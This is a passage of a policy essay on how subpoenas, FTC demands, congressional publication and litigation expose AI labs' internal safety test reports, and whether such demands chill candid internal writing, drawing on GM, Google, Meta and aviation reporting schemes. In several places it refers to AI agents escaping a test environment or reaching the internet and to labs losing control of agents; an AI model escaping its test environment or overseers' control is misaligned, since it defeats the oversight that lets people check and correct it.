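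The Court left open what counts as an assurance. According to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, the department then adopted a reading that favours companies. It advised agencies to treat information as confidential if its owner keeps it private and nothing suggested at the time of submission that the government would publish it.

*Argus Leader* therefore removed most of the advantage of volunteering. A test report that the lab has never shown outsiders probably qualifies as confidential whether the lab volunteered it or was compelled to hand it over. The one argument left to requesters is that releasing the report would cause no foreseeable harm. Since 2016, FOIA has required agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, and a federal appeals court in New York has read this to mean harm to the company's commercial interests. Bad publicity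 about a safety test might count, since a lab can lose customers over it.

### State files

State laws differ a good deal on who may see the report once an attorney general has obtained it by subpoena. In California, an official who reveals what a company handed over under an investigative subpoena commits a misdemeanour, with exceptions such as testimony and court proceedings. The state's public-records law also exempts the attorney general's investigation files from disclosure, even after the case is over.

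Florida's constitution, by contrast, gives people a right to see government records unless the legislature has written a specific exemption. To keep its documents private, a lab answering a Florida subpoena would have to find an exemption that fits, such as protection for trade secrets. When several states investigate together, a careful lab will ask them all to sign a confidentiality agreement before it sends anything, because otherwise a reporter can request the documents from the state with the most open records law.

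A state can publish much more by suing. California's complaint against OpenAI disclosed how many times the company had told the state about losing control of its agents. A state suing the invented lab could quote the score of 66 and would have no reason to quote the pathogen questions. Officials are usually free to publish their own demands, as Alabama did, because a subpoena contains the state's questions rather than the company's secrets.

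### Congress can simply print it

A congressional committee has the most freedom of the four. FOIA doesn't apply to Congress, so outsiders have no right to demand the report from it. But the committee can publish the report whenever its own rules allow, and the lab will find it very hard to get a court to stop it.

The reason is the Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution, which prevents anyone from suing or prosecuting members of Congress over their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest in the meeting's record. The Supreme Court later held that the clause protected him and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging for a private publisher to print the papers.

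Labs can't easily stop the FTC from passing their material to Congress either. When Exxon tried in the 1970s to limit what the FTC could share with Congress, the D.C. Circuit refused to interfere and presumed that committees would handle confidential material responsibly. A lab's lawyers would try to negotiate, perhaps by offering to let committee staff read the appendix in a secure room without taking copies. Committees often accept such terms, but the lab usually can't enforce them if a new chair decides not to honor them.

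The tobacco papers show how useful a committee's freedom to publish can be, since a House committee put about 39,000 of them online while the companies still claimed they were privileged. But a committee's decision about what to publish is political. Members may release the most embarrassing page and leave out the one that explains it, or publish technical detail that an FTC lawyer would have blacked out.

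### From discovery to open court

In a lawsuit, the lab gives the report to the other side's lawyers, often under a protective order. Either side can ask for one by showing "good cause". Judges commonly approve an order that lets each side label its own documents confidential. The most sensitive label restricts a document to the lawyers and their experts, so the injured person who brought the case may not be allowed to read it. Under *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), a protective order can stop even a newspaper from publishing what it learned through discovery, though not what it learned elsewhere.

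Once a lawyer files the report with an important motion, the lab must persuade the judge to seal it, because the public has a presumptive right to read court records. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, requires "compelling reasons" for sealing if the motion is more than loosely connected to the merits of the case. It applied that standard in 2016 at the request of the Center for Auto Safety, the consumer group that had criticised GM's internal report. The group was not an original party to the lawsuit, which concerned Chrysler vehicles, but intervened to get documents unsealed.

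Newspapers use the same procedure, called a motion to unseal. In the invented case, the lab would have good reasons to seal the pathogen questions but much weaker reasons to seal the scores, so a judge would probably order it to file a public version with the appendix removed. The presumption of public access is even stronger at trial, which is how the public heard Murati's testimony about the safety board.

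Most civil cases settle long before trial, though, and many settle before anyone files the most damaging documents. Those documents stay under the protective order, as GM's confidential files did in the Cobalt case.

The European Commission has its own confidentiality rule for documents it obtains under the AI Act. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion makes a test report safer from hackers, but may leave no file for a later researcher to request. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to keep it confidential.

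### What the lab's lawyers can hold back

All of these rules apply only after the lab has handed over the report. Its lawyers will first consider whether privilege lets them withhold it, starting with *Upjohn v. United States* (1981).

Upjohn, a drug company, learned that a foreign subsidiary had made suspicious payments to government officials. Its top lawyer sent questionnaires to managers around the world and interviewed some of them, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protected the answers, even though many of the managers were too junior to decide how the company acted on the legal advice. But the Court said the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an employee who can keep private what she told the company's lawyer about a payment must still say whether she made it.

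The original test report isn't privileged, because the team wrote it to help the lab decide on a release and would have done so even if the lab had no lawyers. Sending a copy to the legal department doesn't change that. Companies sometimes label documents privileged when they aren't. If a lawyer later asked a tester to write a memo so that the lawyer could advise the board on its legal risk, that memo would probably be privileged. Even then, the tester would have to answer if asked under oath how many times the team ran the test and what the scores were.

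A separate, weaker rule protects lawyers' "work product", meaning material that a lawyer or client prepares because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent may still obtain this material if they badly need the facts in it and can't reasonably get them elsewhere. Courts protect the lawyer's own opinions much more strongly.

After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm commissioned a report from Mandiant, a security company. The bank refused to give the report to customers who had sued, arguing that it was protected as work product, but a federal judge ordered the bank to hand it over in 2020. Mandiant had already been working for the bank, which would have wanted much the same report without any lawsuit, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. A lab that commissions a technical review after its models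 escape from a test could lose the same argument.

Suppose the lab does have a privileged report and shows it to the FTC to prove that it is cooperating. The families suing the lab may then demand a copy, and American courts disagree about whether the lab must hand it over. In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), a company had given the Securities and Exchange Commission its law firm's report on suspected bribes. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, held that the company had given up its privilege only towards the SEC. The judges worried that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

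Almost every other federal appeals court has since rejected that idea, including the Ninth Circuit in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). In a dispute over the rights to Superman, a lawyer for the creators' heirs had given privileged documents to federal prosecutors, who had promised not to share them with outsiders. The court held that his opponent, DC Comics, could have them as well. It reasoned that privilege exists to encourage people to talk to their lawyers, and that showing the results to the government does not serve that purpose. A California state appeals court had reached a similar conclusion in 2004.

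Most frontier labs are in California, so a lab's lawyers will normally advise it to assume that showing a privileged report to one agency gives up the privilege towards everyone. They may offer the FTC a presentation of the facts instead and withhold the interview notes and their own conclusions. The FTC then doesn't get the most thorough account of what went wrong. Congress could change this rule, as it already has for banks, which can show privileged documents to their regulators without giving up the privilege towards anyone else.

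Congressional committees are less bound by these rules. They have long claimed the right to decide whether to accept an assertion of attorney-client privilege, although the Supreme Court suggested in *Mazars* that witnesses keep that privilege before Congress.

### The 2023 leak and the case for secrecy

In July 2023, the *Washington Post* obtained the FTC's demand to OpenAI despite the agency's confidentiality rules. Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* described a 20-page request for records. ArentFox Schiff called the leak extraordinary because outsiders rarely learn that a consumer-protection investigation exists until the FTC closes it or sues. Altman promised to cooperate but wrote that it was "very disappointing to see the FTC's request start with a leak", according to EM360Tech.

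The leak illustrates the argument about fairness. Many investigations end without any action, and a company can't clear its name when nobody has brought a charge. OpenAI had to answer questions from customers and reporters about the investigation, while the FTC never said publicly whether it had found anything. But the leak didn't expose any of OpenAI's secrets, and the public learned from it which risks the government was asking about.

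The fairness argument also depends on officials respecting it when publicity suits them. The FTC confirmed its October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. Section 57b-2 didn't prevent this because it protects only what companies hand over. Companies may also have to disclose an investigation themselves. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By then both companies had received the bad publicity that secrecy is supposed to prevent, although the public had seen none of the evidence.

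Security is a better reason for secrecy, at least for part of the file. A full account of how a model got out of a test could help someone repeat the attack, and the pathogen questions could do more harm. Each extra copy could also be stolen. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken records on more than 21 million people from its personnel agency, so a lab has some reason to worry about whether the government could protect a list of the lab's weaknesses.

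But the dangerous parts are usually easy to separate from the parts that explain a decision. The numbers 66 and 57, and the name of the manager who refused a third run, wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The FTC's rule nevertheless covers the whole report, so outsiders can't check whether the agency understood it, and people at other labs can't learn from the mistake. Hardly anyone could tell if the FTC closed the case for a bad reason.

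### Reports that name no one

A study under section 6(b) lets the FTC publish some of this. Different rules apply to the answers because the FTC isn't investigating a possible violation. The company marks what it considers confidential. If the FTC disagrees, it must give the company at least 10 days' notice before publishing, and the company can ask a court to stop it. The FTC can also publish the results of a study, as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets or a company's confidential information.

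For example, the FTC could ask every frontier lab how often it repeats a dangerous-capability test after a bad result, and whether the people who approve releases see every run. The FTC could then report that four of the seven labs show their release committees only the final score. The public would learn that the invented lab's behaviour was common, without learning which labs do it or seeing any test questions.

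The underlying answers would probably not become public. The Capitol Forum, a news service, asked the FTC for what PROS, a pricing-software company, had submitted to an earlier 6(b) study. The news service accepted that some of the material was confidential but argued that basic descriptions of the company's products weren't. According to the FTC's log, the agency cited both of its confidentiality statutes and the exemptions for commercial information and personal privacy.

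There are also so few frontier labs that if the FTC wrote that one had overruled its safety staff nine times in a year, reporters would soon work out which lab it was, so the agency might leave the figure out. *Argus Leader* may make the agency even more cautious. In that case the Supreme Court read "confidential" broadly in Exemption 4, and section 46(f) protects "confidential" commercial information in almost the same words. If the FTC reads the word as broadly, nearly anything a lab keeps to itself could qualify, and the agency would have to describe it in terms general enough to fit several companies.

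## Do compulsory demands make people inside companies less candid?

A lab can't know in advance whether a document will end up in a confidential FTC file or a public lawsuit. One easy precaution is to have fewer damaging documents. If compulsory demands lead companies to do this, each demand may reveal some of what a company did in the past but leave less for later investigators to find.

This is hard to test because investigators can't count the memos that people decided not to write. Most of the evidence comes from training slides, testimony, and judges who noticed that a company had surprisingly few records.

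### What a written warning costs

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. A lab's test environment has a fault that will cost the lab $10 million in repairs and lost business unless someone fixes it. A tester is deciding whether to write a memo about the fault. If the memo would raise the chance of a fix by 20 percentage points, it is worth $2 million to the lab on average.

But if the memo came out in a lawsuit, the lab would owe an extra $50 million, because it could no longer claim that nobody had known. With a 2% chance of disclosure, the expected cost is $1 million and the memo is still worth writing. At 5%, the expected cost is $2.5 million. A lab that cared only about money would prefer the tester to keep quiet if the chance of disclosure were above 4%.

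But the $50 million liability is for a lab that ignored the warning. A lab that heeded it could show a court that it took the danger seriously. If that cut the liability to $10 million, the expected cost at a 5% chance of disclosure would be $500,000. Writing the warning down would again be worthwhile, and would remain so until the chance of disclosure reached 20%.

Fear of disclosure therefore most discourages warnings that a company won't act on. If the chief executive has already decided that the launch date won't move, a memo can't raise the chance of a fix. It has no benefit to the lab, so even a tiny chance of disclosure is enough reason not to write it. Unfortunately, an investigator would learn the most from those memos.

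The calculation also changes if the tester can tell her manager about the fault in conversation. Suppose that gets the lab 15 of the 20 points. Writing the warning down then adds only 5 points, worth $500,000, and a 2% chance of disclosure is enough to outweigh that gain. So a company can discourage memos and still want its staff to raise problems in person.

Subpoenas account for only part of the risk that a memo will reach outsiders, since memos also leak. If the chance of a leak alone were 5%, abolishing subpoenas still wouldn't persuade a deterred employee to write the memo.

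The tester also has her own reason to put a warning in writing, because it protects her if the fault later hurts someone and the lab looks for a person to blame. A company that wants less in writing may therefore have to teach its staff to write less, and several companies have done so.

### Words for GM's engineers to avoid

At a 2008 technical symposium, General Motors used slides that taught engineers how to write about possible safety problems, according to Fox Business' *GM to engineers*. The slides listed dozens of words and phrases to avoid. Some were macabre jokes, such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "you're toast", but the list also included "safety", "serious", "failure" and "defect", CNN (2014) reported. GM wanted engineers to write that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective, and to replace "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter".

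GM said it banned the words because they were vague, which was a reasonable concern. One of its model sentences says that the windshield wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes, which is much more useful than "dangerous wipers". But an engineer who can't write "safety" will struggle to show a busy manager which of fifty reports to read first. When David Friedman, then acting head of the car safety regulator NHTSA, announced GM's fine, he called such words essential for telling superiors about a suspected problem (Friedman 2014, *GM Consent Order Press Conference*).

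The slides also give some evidence that GM's motive was concern about lawsuits. Jennings (2016) quotes the report that Anton Valukas wrote for GM after its ignition switch recall. According to Valukas, the training described a memo in which a senior manager at another carmaker had warned against surveying a problem, because a survey could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". A lawyer for an injured customer had used the memo against that carmaker.

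GM also worried about publicity. It told staff to ask themselves how they would react if their words appeared "in a major newspaper or on television", and complained in one slide that recalls and NHTSA investigations were in the headlines every week. Even before the training, staff avoided words that might attract regulators. A draft 2005 service bulletin about the ignition warned that cars could "stall", but GM removed the word before sending the bulletin to dealers and NHTSA, according to CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014).

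Some GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed that GM's lawyers didn't want any. Valukas found no lawyer who had given that instruction, no witness who could name one, and no document containing it. He compared the belief to an urban myth that employees had passed on for years. Without notes, GM's own staff, like outsiders, often had no clear record of who had attended a meeting or what they had decided.

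It is unclear how much this delayed the recall. The engineers had also misunderstood how the airbags worked, and Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told Valukas that engineers on an earlier vehicle had kept quiet about problems for fear of delaying its launch. Valukas thought it was hard to tell whether the company's general culture was to blame.

NHTSA obtained the slides through its investigation and then made GM retract them. Its May 2014 consent order requires GM's training to "expressly disavow" statements of the kind that diluted the safety message. Most of GM's duties under the order lasted three years, but this one has no end date. So a compulsory demand can also uncover a company's efforts to discourage plain writing and help reverse them.

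### Google's disappearing chats

Google relied more on deleting messages than on choosing words carefully. In 2008 its top lawyer, Kent Walker, sent staff a memo warning that frank comments could be "used against" the company in litigation, and announced that Google would keep certain chats for less time. *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* (Edelman, 2025) collects the records from several later lawsuits. Edelman is a critic of Google, but many of the admissions he cites came from its own executives. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, testified that he knew chats could be deleted after 24 hours even when a lawsuit obliged Google to keep them. He had once asked colleagues to turn off a group chat's history.

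Google also ran a training programme called "Communicate with Care". In a March court filing, the Justice Department (2022) accused the company of teaching employees to add a lawyer, a privilege label and a generic request for advice to any sensitive email. The copied lawyers often did not reply. Pichai admitted that he had sometimes marked emails as privileged just to keep them confidential, and Google eventually withdrew or reduced its privilege claims over more than 40,000 documents. Some of the training was harmless, such as a rule against communicating "When Angry or Tired", which the law firm Sidley mentions in a summary.

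The strongest evidence that this worked comes from Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search. Mehta, who had seen the company's files, wrote that it was no wonder the case lacked the blatant messages found in earlier ones, such as the government's case against Microsoft. He concluded that Google had learned from what other companies were forced to reveal in those cases and had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence".

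Judges haven't agreed on what to do about it:

- James Donato, who heard a case about Google's app store, found that Google had given each employee "carte blanche" to decide which chats to keep, according to Fox Business' *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages*. He let the jury assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google. Google replied that its teams had "conscientiously worked, for years" on the other side's requests.
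- Mehta declined to punish Google because he could rule against it without assuming anything about the deleted chats, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'*.
- Leonie Brinkema, who heard a case about online advertising, wrote that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", as Edelman, in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, notes.

Google lost all three cases, so its opponents evidently found enough other evidence. But a company that reads these rulings will learn that it may face little penalty for deleting chats. In the invented calculation, a large fine for destroying records would make silence expensive too, and could make writing the better choice again.

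Google's example also illustrates the difference between candor among colleagues and disclosure to outsiders. Staff who know that a chat will be deleted may speak more frankly to each other, but outsiders can't learn anything from it. The deletion also hurts the company, because an engineer who joins a year later can't read what her predecessors worried about.

### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

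At Meta, the dispute is about whether lawyers interfered with research. Meta handed over documents in the District of Columbia's lawsuit about harm to teenagers, and the District's lawyers noticed that four of them recorded Meta researchers discussing advice from the company's lawyers. Meta demanded those four back, claiming they were privileged.

The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes the four documents, which Judge Yvonne Williams read in private. In two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenage users were vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. In the third, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation to executives on harmful content. All four date from between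 November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta was already facing a large group of related lawsuits.

On October 23, 2025, Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which Minnesota had used against the tobacco companies. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its liability, but said in a footnote that she wasn't deciding whether it had done so. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

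Two California courts considered the same documents and refused to apply the exception. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the federal court's reasoning. For two of the documents, the researchers had only discussed changes that they didn't make. The slides for executives did change, but Meta still had the earlier versions, so nobody had destroyed any evidence. The court ordered Meta to produce those versions, which would let the other side see what had changed. The D.C. Court of Appeals declined in July 2026 to overturn Williams's orders, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

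The federal court's solution relies on comparing drafts, so it works for a deleted sentence but not for a study that a researcher never began because a lawyer talked her out of it. The other California court, in Los Angeles, treated advice about the direction of future research as privileged, provided the company didn't destroy or hide evidence. A lab's lawyer could therefore discourage a test of a dangerous ability, and an investigator might find no result and no explanation of why the test wasn't run.

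A third California judge has since taken a narrower view of the privilege. In August 2026, during a trial of claims by four states, Meta tried to stop a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, from testifying about its lawyers. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and "not protected", according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She planned to rule on each conversation separately and questioned whether Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant.

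In *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta's appeal, two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, argued that staff will stop speaking frankly to lawyers if a judge can later expose the advice. They also defended advice on careful writing as routine, citing a guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". An engineer who writes "this is negligence" may be giving a hasty personal opinion that a jury will mistake for the company's view. That is a fair reason to advise careful writing, but it doesn't justify removing a finding that the researchers believed. The brief also offers no evidence that anyone at Meta or elsewhere had become more guarded with lawyers.

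Meta may also have dropped research because it feared bad publicity. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group, circulated an account of a court filing alleging that Meta cancelled further research after a study suggested that its products harmed users' mental health. According to the filing, the company internally dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative", but one employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect, and another compared keeping quiet to what tobacco companies did with their cigarette research.

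Those two employees put their objections in writing, as did the researchers who described the lawyers' advice. If Meta's lawyers were trying to prevent damaging records, they had little success, and the messages about their advice became some of the most damaging records.

### Why judges doubt the argument

Companies have asked courts to solve this problem with a privilege for self-criticism. The idea goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice case in Washington. The family of a patient who had died wanted the minutes of meetings where staff reviewed their treatment of patients. A federal judge refused, reasoning that doctors wouldn't criticise one another honestly if their comments could become evidence against a colleague, and that future patients would suffer. Lawyers soon began claiming the same "self-critical analysis" privilege for other internal reviews.

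Nearly every state has passed a law protecting hospital peer review, but companies have mostly failed to persuade federal courts to give their own internal reviews similar protection. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member asked for the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit held that even if a privilege for internal reviews existed, it wouldn't cover routine safety reviews before an accident. The court noted that companies have many other reasons to carry out such reviews, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits. The same reasoning would apply to a frontier lab that tested a model before release.

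The Supreme Court considered the argument that forced disclosure discourages candour in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). Rosalie Tung, a business professor, complained of discrimination after the university refused her tenure. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission subpoenaed her file and those of five male colleagues, including confidential reviews by other scholars. The university argued that reviewers would stop being honest if they expected the people they criticised to read their comments.

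All nine justices sided with the commission. They accepted that some reviewers might become less candid but thought that others would support their criticism with specific examples to avoid accusations of bias. They wrote that not all academics would hesitate to "stand up and be counted". At best, expecting outside readers improves a record in this way, and GM's sentence about the wipers is a small example. But the justices had no data on how reviewers behave. They were weighing two plausible guesses, and they put the burden on the party that wanted secrecy.

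The law isn't entirely consistent here. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court accepted, also without much evidence, that employees would tell company lawyers less if their conversations weren't privileged. A company therefore gets more protection for asking a lawyer about a danger than for asking an engineer, which gives it a reason to put lawyers in charge of safety reviews.

### Organisations that learn from being sued

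Some of the best evidence against the claim that legal scrutiny makes people less candid comes from hospitals, where staff know that patients sue. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, surveyed health care professionals across the United States and interviewed 35 people responsible for managing risk or improving safety in hospitals. She found that hospitals had become more open about errors with both patients and staff. They also used malpractice claims to find mistakes that their own reporting systems had missed.

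In *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012), she reported something similar about a handful of police departments. Lawsuits alerted these departments to incidents that officers hadn't reported, and the files often contained more detail than internal investigations did. At GM, too, a bereaved family's expert discovered the changed ignition switch before the company's safety staff did.

Schwartz's evidence is limited because hospital risk managers were describing their own institutions and may have exaggerated how open those were. Peer-review laws also protect much of what hospital staff say to one another, so her findings don't show that candour would survive without any protection. Organisations can learn from being sued, but her earlier research found that most police departments made little effort to do so.

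Environmental law offers a more direct test. In the 1990s, roughly half of American states passed laws to encourage companies to check their own plants for pollution offences. Some made the reports of these audits privileged, some gave companies immunity for offences they found, reported and fixed, and some did both. If fear of disclosure had been stopping companies from checking, plants in those states should have started auditing more than plants elsewhere.

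*State Environmental Audit Laws and Policies* (1998), by the National Conference of State Legislatures, compared manufacturing plants and found that the laws had made no significant difference to whether plants audited themselves. Companies may already have been auditing for other reasons, much as the judges in *Dowling* assumed. Another possible explanation is that the protection was weak, because a state's privilege doesn't bind a federal court hearing a case under federal law.

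In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a federal programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own environmental violations. Plants were more likely to confess if officials had recently inspected them or taken action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Government pressure and a promise not to punish disclosures both seemed to bring out more information.

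In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies reported under this programme with those that officials found in the usual way. They concluded that the self-reported violations were typically minor, and more likely to be about paperwork than emissions. That fits the invented calculation fairly well. Companies will write down and report the problems they can fix cheaply and leave the expensive ones for others to find.

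None of these studies measured candour inside a company, and an engineer might speak openly in a meeting even if her employer reports nothing. Still, the studies weaken the argument that privilege alone would produce much more honest self-examination.

### Are frontier labs writing less?

Most claims about chilling effects at AI companies are still predictions. When people have described actual changes in behaviour, they have usually blamed leaks or publicity rather than subpoenas.

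| Case | What people have observed | What might follow | What people fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama's request for names | A legal order to list every employee who has raised a concern | Fewer signed objections | Managers and officials learning who objected |
| The FTC's inquiry into METR | METR has continued to publish criticism | Labs sharing less with evaluators | Compulsory demands |
| OpenAI's subpoenas to critics | Complaints of intimidation, and one report of trouble getting insurance | Former staff avoiding these groups | Compulsory demands |
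| OpenAI's economic research | Anonymous reports of caution about publishing, and at least two departures | More researchers leaving | Bad publicity |
| Sutskever's memo about Altman | He sent it as a disappearing email | Other executives doing the same | Leaks |

The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena is the demand most likely to affect whether staff speak up. Request 8 requires OpenAI to identify staff who have raised concerns about model testing, which means giving each person's name, home or business address, telephone number and email. OpenAI must also keep its answers up to date, so it may have to add someone who objects next month. The instructions contain no promise to keep the names confidential.

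The subpoena requires OpenAI to list everyone who has objected to a test, and OpenAI probably had no single list like that before. The state reasonably wants the list to find witnesses, but an anxious employee could see it as her employer's record of troublemakers. She might prefer to raise her next concern aloud or through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires.

An employee who objected might instead want her name in an official document, which would prove that she had objected first if OpenAI later punished her. Nobody outside the company knows which reaction is more common, or whether staff have written fewer objections since August. OpenAI fired three safety employees about six weeks after Alabama issued the subpoena, but neither side connected the two events in its published explanations. The firings have probably given the remaining staff more reason to worry about their managers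 than about Alabama.

### Evaluators and critics

Demands can also reach people who study the labs from outside. Constantin (2026) reports in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* that the FTC plans to request information from METR as well as from the companies. If a lab expected the FTC to get METR's notes, it might let METR's staff read documents on a screen but not take copies, or refuse to answer follow-up questions in writing. METR might keep fewer rough notes, since someone reading them later could mistake a discarded suspicion for a finding.

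All of this is prediction. Five weeks after Capelouto and Gold reported that METR was part of the inquiry, METR published the assessment that contradicted Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers, and didn't cite the FTC's inquiry as a reason. One assessment can't settle the question, especially since Anthropic presumably agreed to the review before the inquiry became public. The next few agreements between labs and evaluators will be better evidence if the parties publish the terms.

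Labs can send subpoenas too. NBC News reported that in 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena demanding his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics.

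Musk had an interest in OpenAI's restructuring, so a question about his money was relevant to the case. It is less clear why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, another group that received a subpoena, said he then had trouble insuring the group. For a small group, this could be a more serious problem than intimidation. Even so, Calvin and Johnston both kept criticising OpenAI in public, and the subpoenas brought their groups more attention.

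A former employee thinking of talking to one of these groups may have concluded that her messages could end up with OpenAI's lawyers. If people like her stay away, the groups will have less to pass on to officials, and nobody will be able to tell how many conversations were lost. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", did write publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". He added that he might be risking his career by doing so, a risk that came from his employer rather than a court.

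The reports about OpenAI's economic research also concern the company's image. Four unnamed people told *Wired* that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI could do to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI answered that it had only widened the research team's scope. At least two researchers left, partly over this issue. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported that one of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was under pressure to act as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". He now works at METR.

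Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* points out that the team's head reported to Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's public affairs. Miles Brundage attributed his own trouble with publishing at OpenAI to the company's high profile and the many angles from which people reviewed its work. Neither he nor Cunningham blamed subpoenas, and a company worried about headlines would have the same reason to hold back research even if the FTC had never sent it a demand.

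If Cunningham's team had drafted a study of job losses that OpenAI then declined to publish, the draft should still be in OpenAI's files. An investigator could demand it, along with the emails about why it wasn't published. The subpoena would then restore some of the candour that fear of publicity had removed. But if researchers learn which questions make their managers uncomfortable and stop asking them, there will be no draft to demand.

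## How could a demand learn more and silence less?

In aviation, health care and cybersecurity, as with frontier labs, officials want frank accounts of mistakes from people who expect those accounts to hurt them. In each of those three fields, American law protects reports made for safety reasons but still lets officials or courts compel at least some of the evidence behind them.

| Arrangement | What the law protects | From whom | What it leaves out |
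|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports (part 193 of the federal aviation rules) | Safety information that people volunteer under an approved programme | The public, and people who subpoena the FAA without a court order | Facts the FAA learns another way, criminal investigations, and hazards that nobody has fixed |
| Patient safety organisations (a 2005 Act) | Analysis of errors that hospitals send to an outside safety body | Almost everyone, including courts | Medical records, and reports that other laws require |
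| Cyber-incident reports (CIRCIA, a 2022 Act) | Reports to the US cybersecurity agency, and papers made only for them | The public, people suing the company, and most regulators | The company's ordinary records, and protection from regulators for answers it gives only under subpoena |

### Protecting the report and compelling the evidence

Under a program described in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), airline employees can report their own safety violations to their employer and the FAA without fear of reprisal. A committee reviews each report and may recommend a remedy. According to WYVERN's *FAA ASAP Client Guide* (2026), exclusions include reckless or intentional conduct and reports involving possible crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification.

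Under a separate rule, *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), the FAA can keep safety information confidential if it finds, among other things, that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering more. It then refuses public records requests. If someone subpoenas the information, the FAA asks the person who submitted it, and releases it only if the submitter and the agency both agree or a court orders the release. But the rule protects only the submission, so the FAA can disclose the same fact if it learns of it from another source. It can also disclose a report to get a continuing hazard fixed.

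In an emergency, the FAA can grant this protection for up to 60 days after a spoken request. A similar arrangement could let a lab whose AI agents had just reached the internet tell officials before its lawyers had worked out its liability.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It can't fine anyone, but under the U.S. Code it can subpoena witnesses and evidence, ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and inspect any record related to an accident. The FAA's secrecy rules don't limit its investigations. In return, the U.S. Code bars people suing for damages from using any part of the board's accident report. They can still use factual reports by the board's investigators, so a bereaved family can't use the board's opinion about the cause in court but can use much of the evidence.

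The board can't publish cockpit recordings, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. A similar rule for a lab's chat channels would let the public read the biologist's objection without reading everything else her colleagues wrote that week.

It is hard to tell how much safer these arrangements have made flying, because aircraft and training improved over the same years. People do use them, and an older confidential system run by NASA has received around two million reports since 1976. But the number of reports can be misleading. Reported errors by air traffic controllers rose from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 the next year, while the FAA was introducing a no-punishment programme for controllers, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012). Controllers may have become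 more honest, made more mistakes, or both.

Hospitals have stronger protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, which compares errors from many hospitals. People suing the hospital normally can't obtain that analysis, and the hospital can't punish an employee for reporting in good faith. A judge can release the analysis in a criminal case, but only after reading it in private and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and that the evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

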